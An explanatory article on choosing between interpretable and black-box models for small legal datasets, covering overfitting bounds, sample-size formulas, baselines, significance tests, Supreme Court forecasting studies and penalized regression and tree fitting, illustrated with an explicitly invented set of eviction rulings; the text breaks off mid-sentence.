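# Choosing between interpretable and black-box models for small legal datasets

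## The models, the data and the claim

Courts, law firms and researchers fit statistical models to records of past cases. Each record pairs an outcome, such as "the tenant won" or "the defendant missed the hearing", with facts about the case, called features. The model uses these records to estimate the outcome of a new case. Legal datasets are often small, with a few hundred or a few thousand cases, and anyone who works with one has to choose between an interpretable model and a black-box model.

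An interpretable model is one whose whole calculation a person can read and follow, such as a short decision tree or a linear model with few features. Rudin (2018) acknowledges in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that no single definition fits every field. For tabular data, though, brevity is a useful measure, because people can handle only about seven items at once. Such a model needs no separate explanation. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) defines its explanation as an exact representation of its own logic.

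A black box is a model whose calculation people cannot follow. According to Rudin, this is either because the function is too complicated for anyone to understand or because its owner keeps it secret. Large neural networks are too complicated to follow, while COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions, has a proprietary formula.

### Three legal uses of a model

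A lawyer might want a model to estimate whether a client's claim will succeed. Researchers call this task legal judgment prediction, but much of the work published under that name does something else. Medvedeva and McBride (2023), in *Legal Judgment Prediction*, reviewed 171 papers that claimed to predict court decisions and found only 12 with suitable data. Most of the others gave the model facts taken from the finished judgment, which does not exist when a lawyer needs the prediction. *Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions* (2023) distinguishes three tasks. Outcome identification means finding the verdict in the text of a judgment. Outcome-based categorisation means sorting finished judgments by outcome, using the rest of their text. Outcome forecasting, which is the task the lawyer needs, means estimating a future decision from material that already exists.

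Other models predict a person's conduct, usually reoffending or failure to appear in court. *From Arraignment to Resolution* (Rosen and Culotta, 2026) lists both as targets alongside pretrial release. A small decision tree reproduced in *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (Rudin and Carlson, 2019) predicts arrest within two years for anyone with more than three prior crimes. For everyone else, it predicts no arrest if they are 26 or older, and below that age the prediction depends on the number of priors and any juvenile record. These outcomes occur outside the courtroom and are recorded imperfectly. An arrest does not prove an offence, and a missed hearing can be recorded only for someone a judge released.

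A model can also be used to describe how judges decide, rather than to forecast. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) fitted small decision trees to the bail decisions of 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, to learn whether each magistrate follows something like a simple rule. A decision that no good tree reproduces may point to an error in the record or a fact missing from it.

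What counts as a correct answer depends on how the model will be used. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 debt cases in which the Superior Court of Los Angeles had granted default judgment, which a court gives when the defendant does not respond. In 4% of the cases, they found defects that should have prevented judgment. A model that predicted this court's rulings perfectly would repeat those mistakes. Such a model would suit a lawyer who wants to know what the court will do. Because it would be useless to a court that wants to catch its own errors, the researchers labelled the cases afresh instead of training on the historical rulings.

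### Why legal datasets are small

People have to read the case files to produce the data. In the Los Angeles audit, a file ran to about 55 pages, and law students took 14.1 minutes on average to check one against the legal requirements. Three students checked each case independently, so producing 188 rows of data took roughly 130 hours. Worledge and colleagues report that the students did not always agree, with Cohen's kappa between 0.50 and 0.77 for the five requirements that at least one case failed. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. More detailed coding takes more work. The standard database on the United States Supreme Court has 240 variables coded by experts, and Medvedeva and McBride note that other courts rarely have anything like it.

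Language models now do part of this coding. In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026), a study of the UK Employment Tribunal, people labelled 1,128 of 33,158 claims and a language model labelled the remaining 96.6%. This makes the table grow quickly but also adds the model's mistakes to it. *HKJudge* (2026), a corpus of Hong Kong judgments, found that language models still did noticeably worse than expert annotators. That comparison included GPT-4, which is now old, so hand coding may be less of a bottleneck than the result suggests.

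A large number of disputes may yield few usable rulings. *Landlord eviction claims rose 6% before new legislation* (Loc, 2026) reports that landlords issued 22,733 possession claims between January and March 2026, but a claim is only the start of a case, and many courts publish only some of their decisions. Studying individual judges divides the data further. The Harris County study had over 22,000 cases, about a thousand per magistrate, and Manchanda and colleagues still had to drop three magistrates who had decided too few.

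The law also changes, and earlier rulings then reflect the old rule. The housing charity Shelter's *What the Renters' Rights Act means for possession claims* explains that an English court must grant possession once a landlord proves a mandatory ground, such as ground 8 for rent arrears. According to Shelter, the arrears needed for ground 8 rose on 1 May 2026 from 8 weeks' rent to 13, or from two months' rent to three for tenants who pay monthly. A tenant ten weeks behind would have lost on that ground in April but not in May. A researcher who pools rulings from both months has more cases, but they were decided under different rules.

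The remaining obstacle is access to court records. Courts tend to be conservative about opening judicial data, according to the survey *Large Language Models Meet Legal Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Some allow access only in person, or only for a fee. Even researchers who get the records may be unable to share them. Rosen and Culotta, for example, could not redistribute theirs for legal and privacy reasons and instead released a synthetic dataset with the same structure. Access policy varies a good deal between countries. China has put millions of cases online. France promised in 2016 to release all judicial decisions, and Stern (2025), in *Data Politics*, traces how the French legal profession renegotiated that transparency over the following years.

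### One invented dataset and four models

The following dataset of 300 eviction rulings is invented, as are all the weights and rules fitted to it. The tenant won 90 of the cases and the landlord won 210. A coder has recorded 12 yes-or-no features of each case, including whether the landlord's notice was defective, whether the tenant had reported repairs in writing, and whether the tenant owed more than three months' rent.

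A linear model gives each feature a weight and adds up the weights of the features that are present. Logistic regression, the usual linear model for yes-or-no outcomes, then converts the sum into a probability. Suppose training produces a starting value of −1.5 and weights of 2.0 for a defective notice, 1.0 for repairs reported in writing, −1.5 for arrears above three months, and 0 for the other nine features. A tenant with a defective notice, written reports and low arrears has a score of 1.5. Anyone with a pocket calculator can use the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−score)) to convert that score into a 0.82 probability of winning. With high arrears, the same tenant's score falls to 0 and the probability to 0.50.

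A decision tree is a sequence of questions. Was the notice defective? If so, the tree predicts a win for the tenant. If not, were the arrears above three months? If so, it predicts a win for the landlord. If not, had the tenant reported repairs in writing? If so, it predicts a win for the tenant, and otherwise for the landlord. This tree has three questions and four end points, called leaves. Each leaf predicts whichever outcome was more common among the training cases that reached it.

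A random forest averages many trees, often hundreds. The training program draws a new random sample of the rulings for each tree and considers only a few randomly chosen features at each question, so that the trees differ. Nobody can follow the average of 500 such trees, although a person could read any one of them with some patience.

A neural network passes the features through layers of weighted sums. With one hidden layer of 20 units, it computes 20 weighted sums of the 12 features, applies a simple non-linear function to each (replacing negative values with zero, for example), and combines the results in a final weighted sum. Even this very small network has 281 adjustable numbers, almost one for every ruling, while logistic regression on all 12 features has 13. Training starts from random values, which affect the finished network. Rudin and Carlson note that a common remedy is to start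 from a model already trained on other data. Such pretrained models contain information that the 300 rulings do not, which makes them the hardest for an interpretable model to outperform.

### Training, testing and overfitting

A model's score on the rulings used to train it is a poor guide to its performance on new cases. Researchers therefore split the data. With 300 rulings, they might fit the model on a training set of 240 and score it on a test set of the other 60. This measurement is crude, because the test set would contain about 18 tenant wins and one more correct or incorrect prediction would change the accuracy by 1.7 percentage points.

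Cross-validation makes better use of the same cases. The researcher splits the 300 rulings into five groups of 60, trains on four groups, tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each group has been the test set once. The average of the five scores is the estimate, and their spread roughly indicates its uncertainty. Researchers also use this procedure to choose settings such as the depth of a tree. A score from the same groups used to choose the settings comes out too high, so careful researchers set aside other cases for the final test.

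The spread of scores across folds matters even with larger samples. Rosen and Culotta compared two kinds of neural network on 2,533 criminal cases, using five-fold cross-validation. On a score that runs from 0 to 1, their transformer reached 0.572 and their recurrent network 0.589, each with a standard deviation of 0.013 across folds, and they treated the two as indistinguishable. The same 0.017 gap between a decision tree and a random forest on 300 rulings would be even weaker evidence that one model is better.

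The reason for this caution is overfitting, which happens when a model learns coincidences in the training cases that do not hold for new ones. Twelve yes-or-no features allow 4,096 combinations, far more than 300 rulings can cover. A tree that keeps splitting can end up with a separate leaf for almost every ruling. It then reproduces the training outcomes almost perfectly, including those decided by chance, such as a tenant's win that happened only because the landlord's lawyer missed a train.

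Statistical learning theory puts a number on the danger. Rudin and Carlson give its most basic result, the Occam's Razor bound. Let |F| be the number of different models that the training procedure could have chosen from, and n the number of training cases. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, for every model in the set,

true error ≤ training error + √( (ln|F| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ).

The invented dataset shows how fast the last term grows. At most 56,320 different rules use no more than three of the 12 features, and the four-leaf tree above is one of them. With all 300 rulings for training and δ at 0.05, the term is 0.15, so the chosen rule's error on new cases will very probably exceed its training error by no more than 15 percentage points. With 3,000 rulings, the margin falls to 5 points. If we allow every possible rule on the 12 features, one for each way of assigning outcomes to the 4,096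 combinations, the term for 300 rulings rises to 2.2. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the guarantee then places no limit on the error.

A complex model may still do well when the bound guarantees nothing useful, because the bound describes the worst case. It also assumes that old and new cases come from the same source, and a change in the law would break that assumption. The bound does show that a simpler model can compensate for a shortage of data.

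The bias-variance trade-off describes the same tension in terms of prediction error. For squared error, the expected error on a new case is the sum of the squared bias, the variance, and noise that no model can remove. Bias is the error that remains, however many cases are used for training, because the model's form is too rigid. If written repair reports help tenants only when arrears are low, a linear model that adds weights will keep mispredicting some tenants' cases unless the researcher adds a feature for that combination. Variance measures how much the prediction would change across different samples of 300 rulings from the same courts. More cases reduce variance but not bias, so a rigid model loses the least accuracy relative to a flexible one when cases are few.

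This argument supports simple models, which are not always the readable ones. A random forest is far more complex than a single deep tree, yet its variance is usually lower, because averaging cancels many of the chance patterns that individual trees fit. Researchers can also constrain a neural network by adding a penalty term during training that keeps its weights small. Theory alone therefore cannot settle which model to use on 300 rulings.

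### The claim in three parts

The claim for interpretable models on small legal datasets combines three assertions:

1. On scarce data the interpretable model predicts about as well as the black box.
2. It is more stable, meaning that it changes less when someone retrains it with different random choices or with slightly different cases.
3. People can answer for it in court.

Rudin is the best-known defender of the first assertion. She calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth for data with naturally meaningful features. Her leading legal example is a model of three rules, using only age and past crimes, that predicts reoffending as accurately as COMPAS. Her condition concerns the quality of the features, though, not the size of the dataset. The evidence is also less independent than it looks, since Rudin is an author of the 2018 paper, the 2019 tutorial and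 the Harris County study. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* reports that there is limited empirical guidance on how interpretable models compare, and that most comparisons use a few hand-picked datasets. The assertion can also fail on its own. If a pretrained model, given the full text of the eviction files, predicts outcomes much better than the four-leaf tree, the tree is less accurate but still as stable and readable as before.

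Ordinary logistic regression with a suitable penalty is stable in one respect. It has a single best set of weights, so two analysts with the same 300 rulings will get the same model, whereas two neural networks trained from different random starts will differ. But an interpretable model can still change when the cases change. Suppose the tree and the forest forecast equally well, and a coder then corrects ten rulings. The tree's first question might switch from the notice to the arrears. Its accuracy would hardly change and anyone could still read it, but the tenant's lawyer would now have a different reason for the same forecast.

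A model can be accurate, stable and easy to read and still be impossible to justify legally. For example, one of the 12 features might record whether the case went to the city courthouse, and carry a large weight because a judge there is lenient. Anyone could see that weight, but it would have no legal ground. Medvedeva and McBride argue that for most users an explanation has to link the facts and the legal rules to the conclusion. They consider this essential where a system decides cases or where people without a lawyer rely on it, and desirable but not essential where a lawyer will supply the reasons. For a researcher describing how judges decide, however, the courthouse weight would be the main finding.

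## Counting the usable cases and setting the score to beat

To judge a model's score, you need to know how many usable cases it is based on and what a trivial rule, such as always guessing the more common outcome, would score on the same cases. Legal datasets often turn out to have far fewer usable cases than they seem to, and a score that sounds high can be no better than the trivial rule's.

### From collected cases to usable ones

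French researchers working with the Ministry of Justice hand-coded 5,453 divorce decisions from 2013. *Predicting Court Decisions for Alimony* (Muhlenbach, Nguyen Phuoc and Sayn, 2020) used this collection to train a random forest to predict whether a court would award alimony and a linear regression to predict how much. Only 3,203 of the decisions raised the question of alimony. The researchers left out 280 in which the court ordered monthly payments, and removed other unusable records. In 1,524 of the remaining cases, the spouses had already agreed on a sum. That left 1,257 contested cases, or 23% of the original decisions.

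The agreed cases are almost perfectly predictable because the judge approved the agreed sum in more than 99% of them. A model that has the spouses' offers and requests among its features can copy the figure without learning anything about incomes or the length of the marriage. Muhlenbach and colleagues acknowledge that estimating the court's decision is a real question only for the contested cases. Agreed cases also raise the baseline. Courts awarded alimony in 2,678 of the 3,203 cases, so a rule that always predicts an award would be right 84% of the time. If all 525 refusals were among the 1,257 contested cases, the same rule would be right only 58% of the time there.

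The random forest predicted whether the court would award alimony with 99.89% accuracy, or about one error in 900 cases, although the same article describes this question as one of the hardest parts of a divorce to anticipate. The forest's AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, was 0.999. Muhlenbach and colleagues describe no separate test set for the forest, and a forest of deep trees usually reproduces the outcomes of its own training cases almost perfectly. The features also include the type of payment a spouse offered, and a spouse who offers a lump sum has largely conceded that something is due. The 99.89% is therefore weak evidence that a forest can forecast contested alimony decisions.

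The same doubt applies to the predicted amounts, because the full model multiplies the regression's estimate by 0 or 1, depending on whether the forest predicts an award. This step cut the median error from €10,640 to €3,950, but the gain is only as reliable as the forest. Even with this step, the average error was about €16,000, compared with an average award of €33,654, and the researchers concluded that they could not fully trust the tool.

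Before settling on the forest's features, Muhlenbach and colleagues ranked them by Gini importance, which measures how much the trees rely on each feature to separate the outcomes. The location of the court came first, with 107.1 against 33.7 for the lump sum requested. This surprised them, since the same law applies throughout France, and they dropped the feature because it has no legal relevance. But the ranking does not prove that the courts decide differently. The collection covered dozens of courts, and if there were 40, each would have only about 31 contested cases. A tree can divide that many courts into two groups in an enormous number of ways, and some of those divisions will fit the training outcomes by luck, so Gini importance tends to favour features with many categories. A researcher could test whether the location's importance is an artefact by shuffling the court names among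 the cases, refitting the forest and seeing whether location still ranks first.

Wrong labels can shrink a dataset further. A widely used collection of European Court of Human Rights cases, published in 2019, has 3,549 training cases labelled "no violation". Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, found that only 652 of those labels were correct. In 2,612 of the other cases, the Court had declared the application inadmissible, for example because the applicant had not yet tried the national courts, so it never decided whether there was a violation. The original labelling also relied on keywords in the Court's conclusion, so it missed violations that the conclusion implied without using the word, such as by awarding the applicant damages.

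The test set had the same fault, and its "no violation" cases fell from 1,024 to 382. Testing on it could not expose the mistakes in the training set, because a model could score well by recognising inadmissible applications instead of forecasting violations. A 2021 version of the data was less affected, keeping 726 of its 762 training cases. To get more cases, Namazov and colleagues downloaded about 390,000 records from the Court's database, of which about 89,000 were in English and had intact metadata. Filtering left 15,221 cases with a violation and 1,573 without.

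### How many features the cases can support

A model needs examples of both outcomes to learn what distinguishes them, so the 1,573 cases without a violation limit what it can learn from this collection more than the 15,221 others do. Statisticians therefore count the cases with the rarer outcome, which they call events, and divide by the number of features. The invented eviction data have 90 tenant wins and 12 features, or 7.5 events per feature. A training set of 240 rulings would contain about 72 tenant wins, or 6 per feature.

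Under an old rule of thumb, a model needs at least ten cases with the less common outcome for each feature, so the eviction data can support nine features. *Reporting methods in studies developing prognostic models in cancer* traces the rule to research on the stability of estimated weights, and warns that selecting features in a small sample produces unreliable weights and inaccurate predictions.

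The count has to include every weight the researcher considered. A yes-or-no feature needs one weight, but a feature with 13 categories, such as the federal circuit an American appeal comes from, needs 12. Features that the researcher tried and discarded count as well. *Peripheral blood T-lymphocyte subsets provide prediction of early postoperative recurrence*, a study of lung cancer patients, had 136 events and 23 candidate features, or 5.9 events per feature. After an automatic search reduced the 23 features to five, the study reported 27.2 events per feature. That figure is too high, because the search used the same patients' outcomes and could have picked features that fitted them by coincidence.

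Even a correct count of usable cases can overstate how much a model can learn about a rare feature. *Adequate sample size for developing prediction models* (Ogundimu, Altman and Collins, 2016) uses the records of more than two million patients to study features that few patients have. If only eight of the 300 eviction rulings involved a tenant with a disability, the model would have eight cases to learn that feature's weight from, however many tenants had won overall.

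The biostatistician Richard Riley and colleagues have replaced the rule of ten with a calculation. It depends on how well the features are likely to predict the outcome, which the researcher has to estimate in advance, usually from earlier studies. The measure is the Cox-Snell R², which is 0 when the features add nothing to the overall share of each outcome. When 30% of cases end one way, its maximum is about 0.71. The main formula limits overfitting:

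n = p / ( (S − 1) × ln(1 − R²/S) )

Here n is the number of cases required and p is the number of weights. S is the number the researcher would have to multiply the fitted weights by to make them right for new cases. An overfitted model has weights that are too large, so S is below 1, and the usual target is at least 0.9. For the eviction data, with p = 12 and an assumed R² of 0.15, the formula gives n = 659 rulings. There are two further requirements. One limits how much the model's fit on its training cases overstates its true fit, and the other limits the imprecision in the estimate of the overall share of tenant wins.

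| Requirement for the eviction data | Rulings needed if R² = 0.15 | Rulings needed if R² = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights need to shrink by no more than 10% | 659 | 296 |
| Fit overstated by no more than 0.05 | 308 | 280 |
| Share of tenant wins known to within 5 percentage points | 323 | 323 |

The minimum number of rulings needed is the largest number in each column. If the features are modestly informative, 300 rulings are less than half of what a model with 12 weights needs, and the researcher would have to cut the list to five features to satisfy the overfitting formula. If the features are twice as informative, the dataset is only 23 rulings short, but it still has just 7.5 events per feature.

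The number of events needed per weight varies in the same way across published calculations. A worked example in *Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models* has 19 weights and a high R² of 0.356, and needs 488 people, with 4.8 events per weight. *Development and validation of a prognostic model for the early identification*, a study of long COVID, assumed an R² of 0.15 for 12 weights and a slightly stricter S, and needed 1,006 patients, with 18 events per weight.

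These formulas cover logistic regression with a fixed list of features. A decision tree or random forest searches through many possible splits and combinations, so counting 12 features understates what it can fit. The formulas also give only the number of cases needed to build a model. The long COVID study required another 988 patients to test its model.

### The score to beat

Always predicting that the landlord wins is right for 210 of the 300 eviction rulings, or 70%. A model has to do better than this baseline to be of any use as a forecaster. Suppose one scores 75% on 100 test cases. The usual approximate 95% interval for an accuracy a measured on n cases is

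a ± 1.96 × √( a(1 − a) / n ),

which gives 0.75 ± 0.085, or about 66.5% to 83.5%. The baseline lies inside the interval, so the test has not shown that the model beats it. The model may well be better, but it would take at least 289 test cases to put a 75% score clear of a 70% baseline. That is nearly the whole dataset. Cross-validation helps by testing on all 300 rulings, but its five models share most of their training data, so the simple interval is then only a rough guide.

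A model can also have high accuracy without having learned anything about the rarer outcome. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracies on each outcome. The rule that always predicts a landlord win has a balanced accuracy of 50%, because it gets every landlord win right and every tenant win wrong.

Researchers often balance the outcomes before training, which changes the baseline. Always predicting a violation would score 91% on the full collection that Namazov and colleagues built, but 50% on the subset they drew for their experiments, which has equal numbers of each outcome. Balancing is a reasonable way to study what a model learns, but accuracy on the subset does not measure accuracy on the Court's real caseload.

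Artificial cases make the problem worse. *JUSTICE* (Alsayed, Syed and colleagues, 2021) started with 8,209 United States Supreme Court cases and had 2,384 left after cleaning. The first party, normally the one that brought the appeal, had won 2,114 of these and lost 270. The researchers made altered copies of the 270 by replacing words with similar ones, then duplicated every case with the parties swapped, which gave 6,928 entries, half of them wins for the first party. Their models scored 59% to 68% on a fifth of these entries. Always predicting a win for the first party would have scored 89% on the 2,384 real cases.

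The copies added no information about why first parties lose, since they all derived from the same 270 cases. If Alsayed and colleagues divided the data after copying, as their description suggests, versions of one case could also have landed in both the training and test sets. The best-scoring method looks up the three most similar training cases, so it would benefit most from near-duplicates. In a separate task, predicting whether the justices would be closely divided, one model scored 61%, but the researchers found that it had predicted "not controversial" every time.

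### Comparing two models on the same cases

When two models face the same test cases, comparing their separate intervals wastes information. Both will usually get the easy cases right and the strange ones wrong. Only the cases on which exactly one of them is right can show which is better. Suppose the decision tree gets 75 of 100 eviction rulings right and the random forest gets 80:

| | Forest right | Forest wrong |
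|---|---|---|
| Tree right | 72 | 3 |
| Tree wrong | 8 | 17 |

The forest was right and the other model wrong in eight cases, and the reverse happened in three. If the models were equally good, each of these 11 cases would be like a coin toss, and McNemar's exact test gives a 23% chance of a split at least this uneven in either direction. That is above the usual 5% threshold for significance, so the forest's five-point lead could easily be luck.

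No five-point lead on 100 cases can pass this test. The best result for the forest would be five cases that it got right and the tree got wrong, with none the other way, and even that has a probability of 6.25%. With six such cases and none the other way, the probability falls to 3.1%. The same method can compare a model with the baseline, since they differ only when the model predicts that the tenant wins. A model that does so in 15 of 100 cases and is right in ten of them scores 75%, and the chance of a split at least that uneven is 30%.

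A non-significant difference does not prove that the tree is as good as the forest. With 100 cases, the forest could be several points better and the test would usually miss it. Anyone who argues that the readable model predicts about as well has to state how large a loss would be acceptable and show that the data rule out a larger one, which is often impossible with 300 rulings.

### Forecasting the Supreme Court

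The longest record of legal forecasting against baselines concerns the United States Supreme Court, which mostly decides whether to affirm or reverse a lower court's ruling. In 2002, four researchers tested decision trees against lawyers. Martin, Quinn and colleagues (2004), in *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making*, built the trees from all 628 cases that the same nine justices had already decided together. They used six features, all available before oral argument:

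- the circuit the case came from;
- the area of law;
- the type of party appealing;
- the type of party responding;
- whether the lower court's ruling was liberal or conservative;
- whether the appealing party argued that a law or practice was unconstitutional.

Two of the 11 trees predicted whether the Court would be unanimous in a liberal or a conservative direction. If neither predicted a unanimous decision, or if they contradicted each other, the other nine trees each predicted one justice's vote, and the majority of those votes became the forecast. Some of the nine used the predicted votes of other justices as features. A person could follow the whole procedure on paper, though it would take longer than with the four-leaf eviction tree.

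The first split in the tree for Justice O'Connor is whether the lower court's ruling was liberal. If it was, the tree predicts that she will vote to reverse. Two affirmative action cases from the University of Michigan, *Grutter* and *Gratz*, had the same values on all six features and so received the same forecast, which was right about her vote in *Gratz* and wrong in *Grutter*. A random forest or neural network given only these features could not have separated the two cases either. The features left out the details of the admissions schemes that distinguished the cases, which the legal experts could read about.

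The comparison group had 83 experts, of whom 71 were academics and 12 were appellate lawyers. Thirty-eight had clerked for a Supreme Court justice. They forecast cases in their own fields, usually three experts to a case, and could consult anything they liked. The Court heard 76 cases that term, and the researchers excluded eight that were dismissed, had tied votes or had ambiguous outcomes. The trees got 51 of the remaining 68 right, or 75.0%. The experts got 101 of their 171 forecasts right, or 59.1%. If the two were equally accurate, a gap that large would occur 2.5% of the time.

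This probability comes from a test that treats all the forecasts as independent, although the trees and the experts were forecasting the same 68 cases. Martin and colleagues also took the experts' majority view on each case, which was right in 40 cases and wrong in 21. The experts were evenly divided in the other seven. Counting those seven as errors puts the experts' accuracy at 58.8% and the probability at 6.7%. If the experts had been right in the tied cases as often as in their forecasts overall, their accuracy would have been 64.7% and the probability 26%. The trees probably did better that term, but the evidence is weaker than it appears from the headline figures. The forecasts first posted online also contained a programming error, and the researchers later replaced them with corrected ones.

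The experts predicted individual votes slightly better than the trees, getting 67.9% right against 66.7%. The trees predicted outcomes better, largely because they were more accurate on Justices O'Connor, Kennedy and Rehnquist, whose votes mattered most to the majority. The experts did better in eight cases about judicial power, which usually depended on narrow procedural points. In one of them, *Breuer v. Jim's Concrete*, the trees predicted a 5–4 reversal, but all three experts correctly predicted that the Court would affirm unanimously.

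Readable trees trained on only 628 cases therefore beat specialists for one term. However, Martin and colleagues did not compare the trees with a black box or with the rule of always predicting reversal. The trees predicted 51 of 68 cases correctly, which gives a 95% interval for their accuracy of about 65% to 85%. Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2016) report in *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court* that the Court reversed in 63% of cases over 35 recent terms. The lower end of the trees' interval is only just above that average, and the reversal rate in any one term can be well above or below it.

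Katz and colleagues built a random forest to forecast U.S. Supreme Court decisions in every term from 1816 to 2015, training it each time only on earlier terms. It predicted 70.2% of about 28,000 outcomes correctly. The Court affirmed more often than it reversed for most of this period, so "always reverse" would have been a poor baseline. The researchers instead used a rule that predicts whichever outcome was more common over the previous ten terms, and it scored 67.5%. The rule had a slight advantage, because they chose ten terms after checking which length worked best over the whole history. On individual votes, the forest scored 71.9% and the rule 66.2%. *Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court of the United States* (2014) had reported 69.7% accuracy for an earlier version of the model, on 7,700 cases from 1953 to 2013.

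The forest's lead of 2.7 points on outcomes comes to roughly 750 cases over two centuries. Katz and colleagues compared the two accuracies term by term and found that the lead was very unlikely to be due to chance. On 300 eviction rulings, the same lead would be eight cases. The lead also varied over time. In the early decades, the forest did not reliably beat the ten-term rule, which the researchers attribute partly to a shortage of training data. Under Chief Justice Roberts, who took office in 2005, its accuracy fell below that of both the ten-term rule and "always reverse".

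The trees' score of 75%, compared with the forest's 70.2%, does not show that the trees are better. The trees forecast 68 cases decided by justices who had sat together for an unusually long time, while the forest's forecasts covered every change of membership since 1816. The forest also used the time between oral argument and decision as a feature, which nobody knows before the argument.

Boosted trees are another kind of ensemble, in which the training program fits trees one after another and gives more weight each time to the cases that the earlier trees got wrong. On cases from 2005 to 2015, they reached 74% accuracy in cross-validation, against 68% for the baseline of always predicting a win for the party that appealed. Ballotpedia's *SCOTUS case reversal rates (2007 Present)* gives an average of about 73 decisions a year since 2007, so the gain would be four or five more correct forecasts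 a term. That improvement depended on the transcripts of the oral arguments. With case features alone, boosted trees fell more than seven points below the baseline, and a random forest did not beat it either. A lawyer deciding whether to appeal has no transcript yet, and without one the baseline was the most accurate of these methods.

*The Supreme Court*, a set of course slides from Universal AI, compares single trees with ensembles in predicting Justice Stevens's votes between 1994 and 2001. An ordinary decision tree predicted 54.6% of his test votes correctly, with an AUC of 0.619. Random forests or boosted trees scored 61.0%, with an AUC of 0.648. An "optimal" tree, for which the program searches for the best whole tree instead of choosing one question at a time, scored 63.8%, with an AUC of 0.670. The ordinary tree may therefore have done worse than the ensembles because of how the program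 built it, not because it was readable. However, the slides come from the developers of optimal trees. The slides also omit how often Stevens voted each way, so 54.6% may be no better than always predicting his more common vote, and they omit the number of test votes. If a third of the 628 cases were used for testing, the optimal tree's lead over the ensembles would be about six votes.

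## Fitting linear models, decision trees and factor models

Any model of the 300 invented eviction rulings has only 90 tenant wins to learn from. Logistic regression and decision trees handle this by limiting how closely they fit the training cases. Factor models, which researchers developed for trade-secret disputes, also use lawyers' knowledge of which facts help each side.

### Logistic regression with a penalty

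Training a logistic regression means finding the weights with the smallest loss, a number that grows as the model's probabilities move away from what the courts decided. With a penalty, the loss is

loss = −Σ [ y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p) ] + λ Σ w²

The first sum runs over the training rulings, where y is 1 if the tenant won and 0 if the landlord did, and p is the model's probability that the tenant wins. When the model gives a tenant a 29% chance, the ruling adds 1.24 to the loss if the tenant wins and 0.34 if the landlord does. The second sum runs over the weights w, excluding the starting value, and λ controls the size of the penalty on large weights. Researchers usually choose λ by cross-validation, but the result is uncertain with so few tenant wins.

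The eviction model had weights of 2.0 for a defective notice, 1.0 for repairs reported in writing and −1.5 for high arrears. Suppose training with a penalty changes it to

log-odds = −1.5 + 1.2 × (defective notice) + 0.8 × (repairs reported) − 0.6 × (high arrears)

The log-odds are the score that the model converts into a probability. A tenant with a defective notice and high arrears has log-odds of −1.5 + 1.2 − 0.6 = −0.9, which is a 29% chance of winning. The squared weights now sum to 2.44 instead of 7.25, so the penalty is 4.81λ lower. The smaller weights are therefore better under the training objective as long as they worsen the fit to the rulings by less than 4.81λ.

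Each weight can also be interpreted on its own. The weight of 1.2 for a defective notice multiplies the tenant's odds by e^1.2, or 3.3, whatever the other features are. The unpenalised weight of 2.0 would have multiplied them by 7.4. Shrinking overfitted weights usually improves forecasts, but it also biases the weights towards zero. This makes 3.3 a biased estimate for a researcher who wants to describe how judges treat defective notices.

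The lasso penalizes the absolute value of w instead of w², which sets some weights to exactly zero and so removes those features from the model. With few cases, which features it keeps can be close to arbitrary. For example, if tenants who report repairs in writing usually also have a council inspection on file, the lasso may keep either feature and drop the other, and a handful of rulings can determine which.

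### When a feature predicts the outcome perfectly

Suppose eight of the 300 tenants had a disability and all eight won. Without a penalty, training can always reduce the loss by raising the weight on disability, so no finite weight is best. These tenants' rulings add 0.41 to the loss when the model gives each of them a 95% chance of winning, and only 0.008 at 99.9%. Statisticians call this problem separation. Some software prints a warning, and some just stops at a large weight. Either way, because of eight rulings, the model predicts a nearly certain win for every future tenant with a disability.

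A penalty cures the problem because its cost keeps growing with the weight while the improvement in fit runs out. If disability is the only feature and λ is 1, the weight settles at about 1.45, which gives these tenants a 64% chance. The statistician David Firth proposed a different correction in 1993:

loss = −Σ [ y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p) ] − ½ ln |I(w)|

Here |I(w)| is the determinant of the information matrix, which measures how precisely the data determine the weights. The determinant shrinks towards zero as a weight grows towards infinity, so the loss eventually rises. With a single yes-or-no feature, Firth's correction is equivalent to adding half a tenant win and half a landlord win to each group. The tenants with a disability then have 8.5 wins and 0.5 losses, which gives a 94% chance of winning and a weight of 3.77.

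The two corrections therefore give 64% and 94% for the same rulings. Eight cases are too few to choose between them, so the result depends largely on which correction the researcher picked.

It makes sense to read the eight files before applying either one. The feature may be leakage, for instance if the coder took it from a passage the judge wrote to justify the result. It may also reflect a rule of law. If a statute bars unlicensed landlords from recovering possession, a model should predict that they always lose, and a penalty would make its forecasts worse.

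### Greedy trees and optimal trees

The usual program for building a decision tree tries every feature as the first question and measures how mixed the outcomes are in the resulting groups, commonly with Gini impurity. For a group in which tenants won a share p of the rulings, Gini impurity is 2p(1 − p), which is 0 when one side won every ruling and 0.5 when each side won half.

Tenants won 90 of the 300 eviction cases, so the full set has an impurity of 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. They won 55 of the 100 cases with a defective notice and 35 of the other 200, so those groups have impurities of 0.495 and 0.289. The average, weighted by the number of cases, is 0.3575, a reduction of 0.0625. If tenants won 45 of the 120 cases with written repair reports and 45 of the other 180, splitting on repair reports would reduce impurity by only 0.0075. The program therefore splits on the notice first, then repeats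 the search within each group.

This method is called greedy because the program takes the best question at each step and never reconsiders it. It can miss features that matter only in combination. Suppose landlords must use one form for short tenancies and another for long ones, and the tenant wins exactly when the form is wrong. If all four combinations of form and tenancy length are equally common, neither feature reduces impurity by itself. A greedy program then has no basis for choosing a question about either, although the two features together determine the outcome of every case.

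Generalized Optimal Sparse Decision Trees, or GOSDT, is a method that compares whole trees instead. It looks for the tree with the smallest value of

(training errors / n) + λ × (number of leaves)

where n is the number of training cases. With λ at 0.01 and 300 rulings, each extra leaf has to correct more than three errors to be worth adding:

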